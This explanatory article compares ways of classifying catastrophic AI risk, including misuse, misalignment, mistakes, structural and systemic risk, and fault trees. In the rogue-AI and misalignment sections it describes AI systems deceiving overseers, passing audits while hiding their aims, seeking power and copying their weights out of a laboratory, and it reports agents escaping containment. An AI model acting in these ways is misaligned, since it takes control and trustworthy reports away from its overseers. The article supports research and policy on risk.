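# The Risk Space of Advanced AI: How the Ways AI Could Cause Catastrophe Are Classified and Compared

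## What a map of AI risks is and how it differs from a single scenario

The risk space of advanced AI is the full range of ways AI development could go catastrophically wrong. A map, or taxonomy, of this space divides it into named categories, roughly as a medical textbook classifies diseases. Researchers, AI companies and governments have drawn many such maps, and each divides the space differently.

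Four possible catastrophes give an idea of the variety.

In one scenario, a small group uses an AI system to engineer a virus and starts a pandemic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

An AI system slips out from under the people who run it, and they find no way to regain control.

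In one scenario, a handful of people seize a country with the help of AI systems that obey only them. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on this danger, the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also vulnerable.

In one kind of scenario, companies hand one decision after another to AI because it is faster and cheaper, until people have little influence left. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a "production web" of fully automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing that trade mostly with one another. By the time everyone agrees that the firms are doing harm, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off.

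These cases have little in common beyond their scale and the presence of AI. The pandemic requires a person who wants to kill and an AI that obeys. The takeover requires no malicious human. The AI also obeys in the coup, where the problem is whom it obeys. Nobody has to intend the slow decline, and it may not happen on any particular day. A classification scheme that covers all four has to separate cases that call for different treatment. Ideally, it also puts each case in only one category, so that nobody counts it twice.

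### The basic terms

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, that is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how many others would die. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, uses "hazard" slightly differently, to mean the AI model's latent capability. It also warns against confusing hazard with risk. A higher score on a capability test leads to harm only through particular people, targets and weak defences.

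This literature often discusses two causes of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. The pandemic is a case of misuse, and the takeover is a case of misalignment. The coup is also misuse, although the person responsible may be legally entitled to give the AI orders. The slow decline doesn't fit well in either category, because each firm's software does roughly what its managers bought it for, but the firms' combined actions work against human well-being.

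A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but sources disagree about how large. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The second threshold is 20,000 times higher in lives and 100 times higher in dollars, so a "10% chance of catastrophe" means little unless the definition is given. The Californian definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, according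 to the bill analysis for the California State Assembly. This matters for maps of AI risk because it excludes a slow loss of human influence almost by definition, however severe the loss.

Existential risk is a narrower idea because the loss must be permanent. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom judges how serious a risk is by its scope (how many people it affects), severity (how badly it affects them) and probability. Existential risks are those with the greatest scope, since they affect all or almost all future generations, and "crushing" severity. To show why permanence matters, he cites a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A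 nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity would be far worse than peace, but Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% was very much greater, because only extinction would prevent everything that might have come later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Death toll alone therefore doesn't separate existential risks from other catastrophic risks. People could be permanently disempowered yet alive and materially comfortable, so a catastrophe can be existential without killing anyone. One that kills ten million people need not be existential if the survivors recover.

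### Scenarios, threat models and categories

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular risk leads to harm. *Threat Models (AI)*, a short wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, gives a similar definition and a stricter one from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah's version requires both a model of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work) and a model of how that AI then causes an existential catastrophe.

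Sienicki and Sienicki write out the steps for two kinds of case, sudden disaster and permanent disempowerment. In a sudden disaster, a hazardous process involving AI has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails. In permanent disempowerment, institutions transfer important authority to AI systems, human agency erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They stress that each step needs its own argument, since showing that an AI can do serious damage doesn't show that recovery would fail.

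Each detail a writer adds to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. A scenario with five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening if the previous step has happened, has about a 3% chance of coming true (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031). The category that contains this scenario also includes every other route to the same kind of outcome, even routes nobody has written down. Refuting one scenario therefore does little to lower the probability of the whole category, and a vivid scenario is only weak evidence that this probability is high.

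How useful a map is depends on whether its categories are exhaustive, meaning that every possible case falls into at least one, and mutually exclusive, meaning that no case falls into more than one. A map can easily be exhaustive without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting all AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which covers every case but doesn't help anyone understand the disasters.

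It is harder to make the categories mutually exclusive. Among the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, one covers people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and another covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. The researchers concede in a footnote that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The catalogue from which they took the 24 risks handled such overlaps by filing each item under the most relevant heading, which is sensible but doesn't make the headings themselves exclusive.

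The two properties matter as soon as anyone wants to add up. Take invented numbers, and suppose that the first AI catastrophe of the century has a 4% chance of falling into category A and a 3% chance of falling into category B. The chance of a catastrophe in either is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If no case can belong to both categories, their combined probability is 7%. If cases with a total probability of 1% belong to both, it is 6%, and adding the two figures overstates the risk. If the map leaves out a whole category, the result is only a lower bound on the overall risk.

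Jackson and colleagues have this last possibility in mind when they write about the "risk space", the whole territory from which any modeller has to pick a few scenarios. They argue that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and interactions needed to capture it. They also note that safety cases, the structured arguments that developers make for the safety of a system, are not meant to cover it exhaustively. If the scenarios in a model "capture only a fraction of the total risk space", its output may systematically understate the danger. Such an estimate can still help in choosing between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, which requires an upper bound on the risk. The paper covers only a small part of the space: catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some forms of loss of control.

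### Why one misaligned superintelligence came to seem too narrow

For a long time, most serious writing on AI catastrophe concerned a single scenario. Critch and Russell trace the worry back to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to computer scientists. In 1960 Norbert Wiener saw the danger in how hard it is to make sure that the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good added in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly and quickly might escape control. Much of the later work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, combines these two concerns in a scenario where one very capable system has the wrong goal.

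The picture is useful because it isolates a technical problem that researchers can work on, namely how to get one machine to do what one person wants. Stuart Russell used that pairing in 2019 as a model of the relation between humanity and its machines, treating each side as a single party. In 2023, he and Andrew Critch complained that most research papers on society-wide risks had "focused on misalignment of a single advanced AI system". They judged that "this monolithic view of AI technology is not enough", because such harm can also come from several systems interacting or from people misusing a well-aligned system. They responded with an exhaustive decision tree that sorts risks by who is accountable for them.

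In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argued that harmful use by people, failures inside organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI can all contribute to a catastrophe, and that the behaviour of one "rogue AI" cannot represent all three.

The four catastrophes above support the complaint, since only the takeover fits the old picture. But the complaint is about which risks researchers have studied, and it doesn't settle which risk is greatest. A map classifies every risk without showing how much each one matters. Some researchers accept all the categories and still think that one scenario should guide most of the work.

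### What a map is for

A map can reveal risks that people have overlooked. Bostrom found that most discussion of existential risk dealt only with extinction, and added three other classes: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. A map that covered only extinction would omit a future in which people live on comfortably but make none of the decisions.

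A map can also match remedies to causes. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that different routes to catastrophe may need different safeguards, as the four examples show. Checks on who may use a model could stop a would-be poisoner but not a system that evades its developer. To guard against a coup, one would want ways to detect what Forethought calls secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve particular people. For the production web, Critch and Russell look to regulatory foresight and coordination, because no single firm can stop the process by behaving well.

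The remaining use of a map is to compare priorities. Money and attention are limited, and Saeri and colleagues cite a standard rule of risk management, which is to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allocate effort in proportion. This requires a list of comparable risks and a probability for each, but Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios.

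These uses require different map designs. Someone looking for gaps wants the map to be exhaustive and can tolerate overlapping categories. Overlaps are a problem for someone ranking risks or adding them up. Someone choosing remedies mostly needs the categories to be separated by cause, even if they differ greatly in size.

### From a list to two axes

One AI safety writer's notes show on a small scale how a map grows. In June 2025, after four years of acquaintance with the subject, the writer noticed that they had no clear answer to the question of what, concretely, the threats were. Ten minutes produced four items:

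- a misaligned and highly capable AI agent with goals in the real world
- economic disruption
- misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons
- a world war fought with AI tools

The list made the worries explicit, but it had no structure, its items were badly unbalanced, and no one could tell whether anything was missing.

For a lecture to master's students in March 2026, the writer grouped the risks into three clusters: misaligned agents, gradual disempowerment (the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people) and misuse. Economic disruption became part of gradual disempowerment. War with AI tools went under misuse, because in both war and misuse the danger comes from the humans behind the tools. The clusters were more distinct than the earlier items, but nothing yet connected them.

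In June 2026 the writer looked for axes for classifying AI risks. One was the source of the threat, human or AI. The other was the concentration of agency, meaning whether one actor drives the outcome or it emerges from the interactions of many actors, none of whom intended it. Combining the two axes gives four categories.

| | One actor drives the outcome | Many actors produce it together |
|---|---|---|
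| **Humans are the source** | Misuse by a person, group or state | A race between leading AI companies |
| **AI is the source** | A single misaligned agent | Harmful interaction among many AI systems |

The two entries in the right-hand column, the race and the interacting AI systems, were not on the original list. The axes left empty cells for them, which is how a map reveals an overlooked risk. Gradual disempowerment clearly belongs in the right-hand column too, but it fits partly in both rows, because AI systems do the work and people choose to hand it over.

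The grid puts the engineered pandemic and the coup in the same top left cell, even though their remedies conflict. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download puts it within reach of the terrorist, while restricting it to one company or ministry gives the would-be dictator an advantage over everyone else. The writer noticed this too, and concluded that the remedy for misuse depends on who the misuser is. A third axis, for how much power the misuser already holds, would separate the two cases.

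## Dividing risks by cause: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structure

Most of the well-known classifications of AI risk group risks by cause. The argument for doing so is that the same harm can need very different remedies depending on what caused it. Suppose a large city loses power for a month and thousands of people die. A hacker may have told an AI system to attack the grid. The AI system that runs the grid may have cut the power to pursue a goal its developers never intended. That same system may have overloaded a transmission line because nobody had told it that the line needed repair. Or every utility in the region may have dismissed its human operators to keep up with cheaper rivals, so that when something broke, no one knew how to restart the network by hand. Vetting users would stop only the hacker, and better maintenance records would prevent only the overload.

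Sorting by kind of harm would put all four cases under "critical infrastructure" and leave open what to do about them. Sorting by cause separates them. It also groups cases that look unrelated but can be addressed in the same way. For example, a company that checks who its users are hinders poisoners as well as hackers. Sorting by cause also handles unforeseen harms better. Nobody can list every harm that a new technology might do, but even an unforeseen harm will have a culprit, a fault or bad incentives behind it.

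Addressing one cause of risk may not remove the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

### What accident and misuse leave out

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argued that it was too narrow. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking videos to disrupt politics. Accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. People who worried about misuse looked to biotechnology for lessons and discussed reviewing AI research before publication, while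 those who worried about accidents tried to build systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions and whose workings humans can understand.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both perspectives tend to focus on only the last step of the causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then addresses only that step, through ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are more places to intervene.

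Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn largely defensive decisions into an enormous war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and they worked as designed.

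Dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out "structure", a social science term for the environment and incentives within which people act. Misuse might have been avoided if a malicious person had had other motives or no access to the technology, and an accident if an engineer had been more patient or more competent. In both cases, changing one agent reduces the danger. The structural perspective rests on the assumption that in many situations, changing one agent would leave the risk roughly the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set it off.

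Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish two directions of influence. One is that AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that it could retaliate after being attacked. AI might process enough surveillance data for one state to track another's hidden missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons would then be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Any resulting war might not involve AI weapons. They leave open how plausible this is. They see a similar pressure in cybersecurity. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states may feel they must break into each other's networks early. Outside security, they mention monopolies (if AI favours big companies), lost jobs and the erosion of privacy.

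The environment also influences the people who build and deploy AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

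The military version of this pressure is harder to relieve, because knowing that autonomous weapons are prone to accidents does little to deter a country that expects to lose without them. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought the country would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Structure therefore belongs in a classification of causes because, like accident and misuse, it calls for its own remedies. Within a country, regulation and liability law can change the incentives of all competitors at once. No authority can do this between countries, so states have to negotiate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish violations credibly. They cite the Anti-Ballistic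 Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this.

Their examples vary in strength. The nuclear scenario is a conjecture and the railway story is contested. The Uber crash is well documented, but most people would also call it an accident, which raises the question of whether structure is a separate kind of risk.

### A perspective and a category

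In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone report that they kept getting confused about the boundaries of "structural risk". They conclude that structure is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The term can still be used for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but anyone using it this way should say so and accept that the boundary is vague.

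They then sort examples under the two directions of influence and check each for overlap. The Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. When researchers release language models because their careers reward publication, and other people use the models to mass-produce misinformation, the outcome is misuse with a structural cause. But some examples involve neither malice nor incompetence. People may hand control to AI systems step by step because that is the only way to stay competitive. AI may also upset the nuclear balance, or turn markets into monopolies by making large companies easier to run.

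Clarke and Whittlestone call the first direction "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. The immediate cause of the harm may have nothing to do with AI. For example, if AI speeds up biotechnology in general and a terrorist then uses the new techniques to start a pandemic, the pandemic may look like a failure of biosecurity, and a list of AI risks could easily omit it.

Treating structure as a category invites double counting, since the Uber crash would then belong under both "accident" and "structure". But cases with neither malice nor incompetence don't fit under accident or misuse, and they are the best argument for a structural category, even a vague one. Some critics reject the whole division into accident, misuse and structure.

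### Accidents in the organisation and faults in the machine

Later classifications kept misuse, made structure a category and split accidents into separate categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes four sources of catastrophe and ties each to a type of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is environmental or structural, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs result from causes internal to the AI systems.

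Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995 in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. A few people do want mass death, and lack of skill is one of the things that hold them back. The chapter cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, which AI assistants could multiply many times over. Strict proportionality is a crude assumption, since a novice with an assistant may fail where a trained virologist would succeed, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with the number. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing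 drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. To counter malicious use, they recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers.

An AI race leads companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Armies may automate warfare so far that an accident escalates before any human can step in. Companies may put profits ahead of safety and replace their workers until the economy depends on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that, over a longer period, something like natural selection could favour selfish AI systems over cooperative ones. They recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

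Organisational risks can arise without malicious actors or competition between developers. Precedents include the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A laboratory with a weak safety culture might accidentally leak a dangerous system, fail to prevent its theft, neglect safety research or silence employees who raise concerns. Audits, several independent layers of defence and strong information security would help.

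The rogue AI category covers the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than their makers. An AI system may pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, which Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming. Its goals may drift as circumstances change. It may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, or deceive people into thinking that they still control it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these problems more technical than those in the other categories and propose directions for research.

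Under the older scheme, an unlocked laboratory and an AI system that conceals its aims would both have counted as accidents. Separating them is useful because an auditor can find an unlocked door but may well approve a system that behaves perfectly during the audit. The categories still overlap. A theft, for example, starts as an organisational failure and becomes malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, although everyone else faces a rogue AI once the agents are released. They also note that severe malicious use could destabilise society and so make the other risks more likely.

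### Asking who the adversary is

The classification used by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follows the argument from remedies most literally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm, meaning incidents grave enough to "significantly harm humanity", and leaves the exact threshold for society to decide. Dafoe is a co-author, and structure is again included, as one of four areas alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

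The four categories are meant to group pathways to harm that similar measures can address. They are therefore based on abstract features of a case, above all which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than on risk areas such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who has the AI system do harm against the developer's intent. The developer first tests whether a model can enable severe harm. If it can, the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, watches for suspicious use, limits access to vetted users and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A team of testers then acts as a malicious user and tries to get past these safeguards.

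In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might, for example, confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence. Developers try to train an aligned model, with AI systems helping human judges spot flaws they would otherwise miss. In case that fails, developers also treat the model like an employee they don't trust, with narrow permissions and constant monitoring. For misalignment, testers prompt or retrain the model so that it tries to do harm and see how far it gets, rather than posing as outside attackers.

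Neither mistakes nor structural risks involve an adversary. In a mistake, the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it will. For example, it might overload a power line because it is unaware that maintenance is overdue. Structural risks build up over a long time and involve many people, organisations or AI systems. Shah and colleagues define them as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. This definition is close to the test Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019, but adds AI systems to the list of agents.

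Shah and colleagues use the word "know" very broadly for AI systems, which affects what they count as misalignment. A harmful output is misalignment if it has "intrinsic" reasons that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons lie in the AI system or its training, and the system could in principle predict them, whether or not it can put them into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in the surroundings. If an AI system makes a joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake. A lending system that turns down applicants because part of the model responds to their ethnicity is misaligned, even though it has nothing resembling a plan to do harm.

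This makes misalignment a much wider category than the rebellious machine of fiction, but it also makes the boundary useful in practice. Because misalignment is a property of the model, people can in principle find it by examining the model. For the other three areas, they have to look at the setting in which people use it. It is unclear whether anyone can examine a model thoroughly enough to find misalignment, and Shah and colleagues call misalignment an open problem.

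Shah and colleagues develop measures only for misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely. Developers can test systems, roll them out in stages, block actions that fail an automatic safety check, and keep AI out of situations where a few wrong moves would be disastrous. Shah and colleagues see two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something terrible without recognising the danger, and armies might deploy unreliable systems because their rivals do.

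Structural risks are missing for a different reason. Shah and colleagues call them a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own approach and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can hardly create alone. Their examples range from AI companions that draw people away from real relationships to a gradual loss of human control. The omission is weak evidence of how large these risks are, because a company naturally concentrates on what it can fix. A government considering the same four areas might well begin with structural risks.

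Shah and colleagues state that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory, which would involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect that combining the measures for both will mostly work in such cases. Monitoring and restricted access are measures for both risks, though monitoring is directed at the user for misuse and at the AI for misalignment.

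The definitions also leave out harm that the developer intends. Misuse and misalignment both require harm *against the developer's intent*, so neither term applies if the head of an AI company uses its systems to seize power. Yet Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to plot a coup. Shah and colleagues do mention, under misuse, that AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it. But the developer runs the safeguards they describe, so these would offer little protection from the developer.

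### Harm from widespread use

In the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts writes for governments, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into only three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

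The criterion for "systemic" risks differs from the one for "structural" risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that arise from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, whatever the incentives behind it. Mass unemployment, for example, could follow from wide use even without a race. The unstable nuclear balance that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe is a textbook structural risk, but it has no heading in the report. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.

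The report divides loss of control into two kinds, which sorting by cause tends to separate even though the outcome may be much the same. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, and the report classes this as a malfunction. In passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control fades, and the report discusses similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. One can look for active loss of control in the AI system itself, but finding the passive kind requires looking at how people use the system.

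Bengio and colleagues write that active loss of control requires AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The propensity may come from misalignment, but a person could also design or instruct a system to escape control, so the malfunctions category includes a form of misuse. They acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive or mutually exclusive. In February, they also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios, but that judgement was soon out of date. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks contrary to their instructions.

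A category's contents can depend on what the author was asked to cover as much as on any theory of causes. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had the same three groups but counted social and political bias among the malfunctions. That report's systemic risks, as listed in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), also included a global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. None of these are in the 2026 report's list of risks. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of that report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel.

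That panel groups its findings by subject rather than by cause. Its seven domains include economic implications and "human rights, information and democracy", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This suits ministries, which can each turn to the chapter on their own area, but it puts a deliberate disinformation campaign next to a chatbot's unintended errors.

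### Where competition belongs

The schemes disagree most about how to classify competition. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a category of risk, while Clarke and Whittlestone suggest looking for the incentives it creates behind every risk. A third option is to treat competition as a risk factor, as medicine treats smoking, which causes several diseases but is not itself a disease.

Another writer on AI risk arranges these causes by stage. Training an AI system creates misalignment risks, because the system may learn the wrong aims. Even if developers solve this problem and the system does what its users want, deploying it creates misuse risks, because some users want to do harm. Even if society also prevents serious misuse, the spread of AI through the economy, government and the armed forces still creates systemic risks, such as wars that escalate too fast for humans to follow, or companies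 and governments that pursue what they can measure at the expense of what people value. The writer adds that people might mistreat enormous numbers of AI systems that turn out to be conscious, a possibility few maps include. Competition makes all three stages more dangerous, for instance when a company cuts its safety tests short to beat a rival to market.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of Bengio and colleagues' report, made the same distinction in general terms. It separated "risks" from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks at once.

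Treating competition as a risk factor rather than a category makes it easier to count each case only once. If a company under competitive pressure skips its tests and releases an AI system that acts against it, the case falls under both the AI race and rogue AIs in the four-source map. The map by stage puts it in one category and notes competition as a contributing cause. But a category gets its own chapter and its own remedies, while a factor that appears everywhere may end up being no one's responsibility. Competition can also be the main cause, as when well-meaning firms hand their decisions to AI one after another because they would otherwise go out of business. These cases involve no malicious actor or faulty system for competition to make worse, and the map by stage puts them under diffusion.

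The order of the stages is the map's weak point, as its writer concedes. People could cause a catastrophe with fairly weak systems long before anyone trains a misaligned system powerful enough to take over, and risks from different stages may arrive together. The sequence is useful because its "suppose that" steps make clear that solving the problem at one stage does not solve the next one.

### The schemes side by side

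The table places six cases in each scheme, using the scheme's definitions where its authors did not discuss a case. Every scheme has a category for the terrorist. The second and third rows both belong to the old category of accidents, but Shah and colleagues separate them by whether the AI system knows what it is doing. Bengio and colleagues don't draw that distinction between their main categories. Only Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate category for careless organisations.

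| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Map by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to start a pandemic | Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Malicious use | Deployment |
| An AI system hides its aims and escapes control | Accident | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Malfunctions | Training |
| An AI system does harm because it lacks information | Accident | Organisational risks, if anywhere | Mistakes | Malfunctions | No clear place |
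| A careless laboratory lets criminals steal a model | Misuse, if one looks only at the last step | Organisational risks, then malicious use | Misuse | No category for the carelessness | No category for the carelessness |
| Well-meaning firms hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | Structure | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks, in part | Diffusion |
| The head of an AI company uses its systems to seize power | Misuse | Malicious use | No clear place, since the developer intends the harm | Malicious use, but without a heading of its own | Deployment |

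## Dividing risks with an exhaustive decision tree

Each of these cases lacks a clear place in at least one of the schemes compared above: an AI system that does harm for lack of information, a careless laboratory, and a company head who seizes power. Google DeepMind's researchers accept such gaps because they mainly want to group risks that share remedies. Critch and Russell wanted a classification that would cover every case. They borrowed the idea from safety engineers, who draw diagrams called fault trees to work out how a reactor or a rocket might fail.

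### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from one disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the disaster is a blackout in a hospital. It happens only if the mains fail *and* the backup generator fails. The generator fails if it has no fuel *or* if its motor doesn't start. If the mains have a 10% chance of failing during the year, and the generator then has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of a blackout is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. The 5% must be the generator's chance of failing when the mains are down, which may be higher than usual because the storm that cut the mains may also have flooded the generator.

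This tree leaves out the possibility that the cable between the generator and the wards burns through, because nobody thought of it. In NASA's guide to the method, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

A tree is guaranteed to cover every case if each branching is a yes-or-no question. Blackouts can be split by whether the generator ran, rather than by a list of ways it could fail. A burnt cable then belongs on the branch where the generator ran, even if nobody thought of cables. Each case ends at exactly one of the tree's endpoints, or leaves, so the leaves are mutually exclusive as well as exhaustive. The drawback is that the leaves can be vague, and someone reading "the generator ran but the wards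 went dark" wouldn't know to check the cables.

An early fault tree for AI covered a single scenario. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, considered an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans, seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. In their model, six conditions must all hold:

- such a superintelligence is possible
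- people build the AI that starts the process
- containment fails
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI doesn't make its goals safe by itself
- nothing deters it from acting on them

Preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Their tree has no branch for an engineered pandemic. They also assumed, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny was not in itself a catastrophe. Even a complete tree of this kind covers only the ways of reaching the disaster at its root.

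### Five questions, six types

Critch and Russell start from any case in which AI technology causes harm on the scale of a whole society, a much lower bar than extinction. They sort cases by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. A case leaves the tree at the first question answered "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
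|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many firms crash a market |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" | Artificial hate speech, which a company generated to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" | An email assistant learns that it gets better feedback when it makes its users nervous |
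| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A profitable company ignores employees who suspect that its product harms users |
| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | A gang builds AI for terrorism |
| (Yes to all five) | 6. State weaponisation | An army kills civilians en masse with drones |

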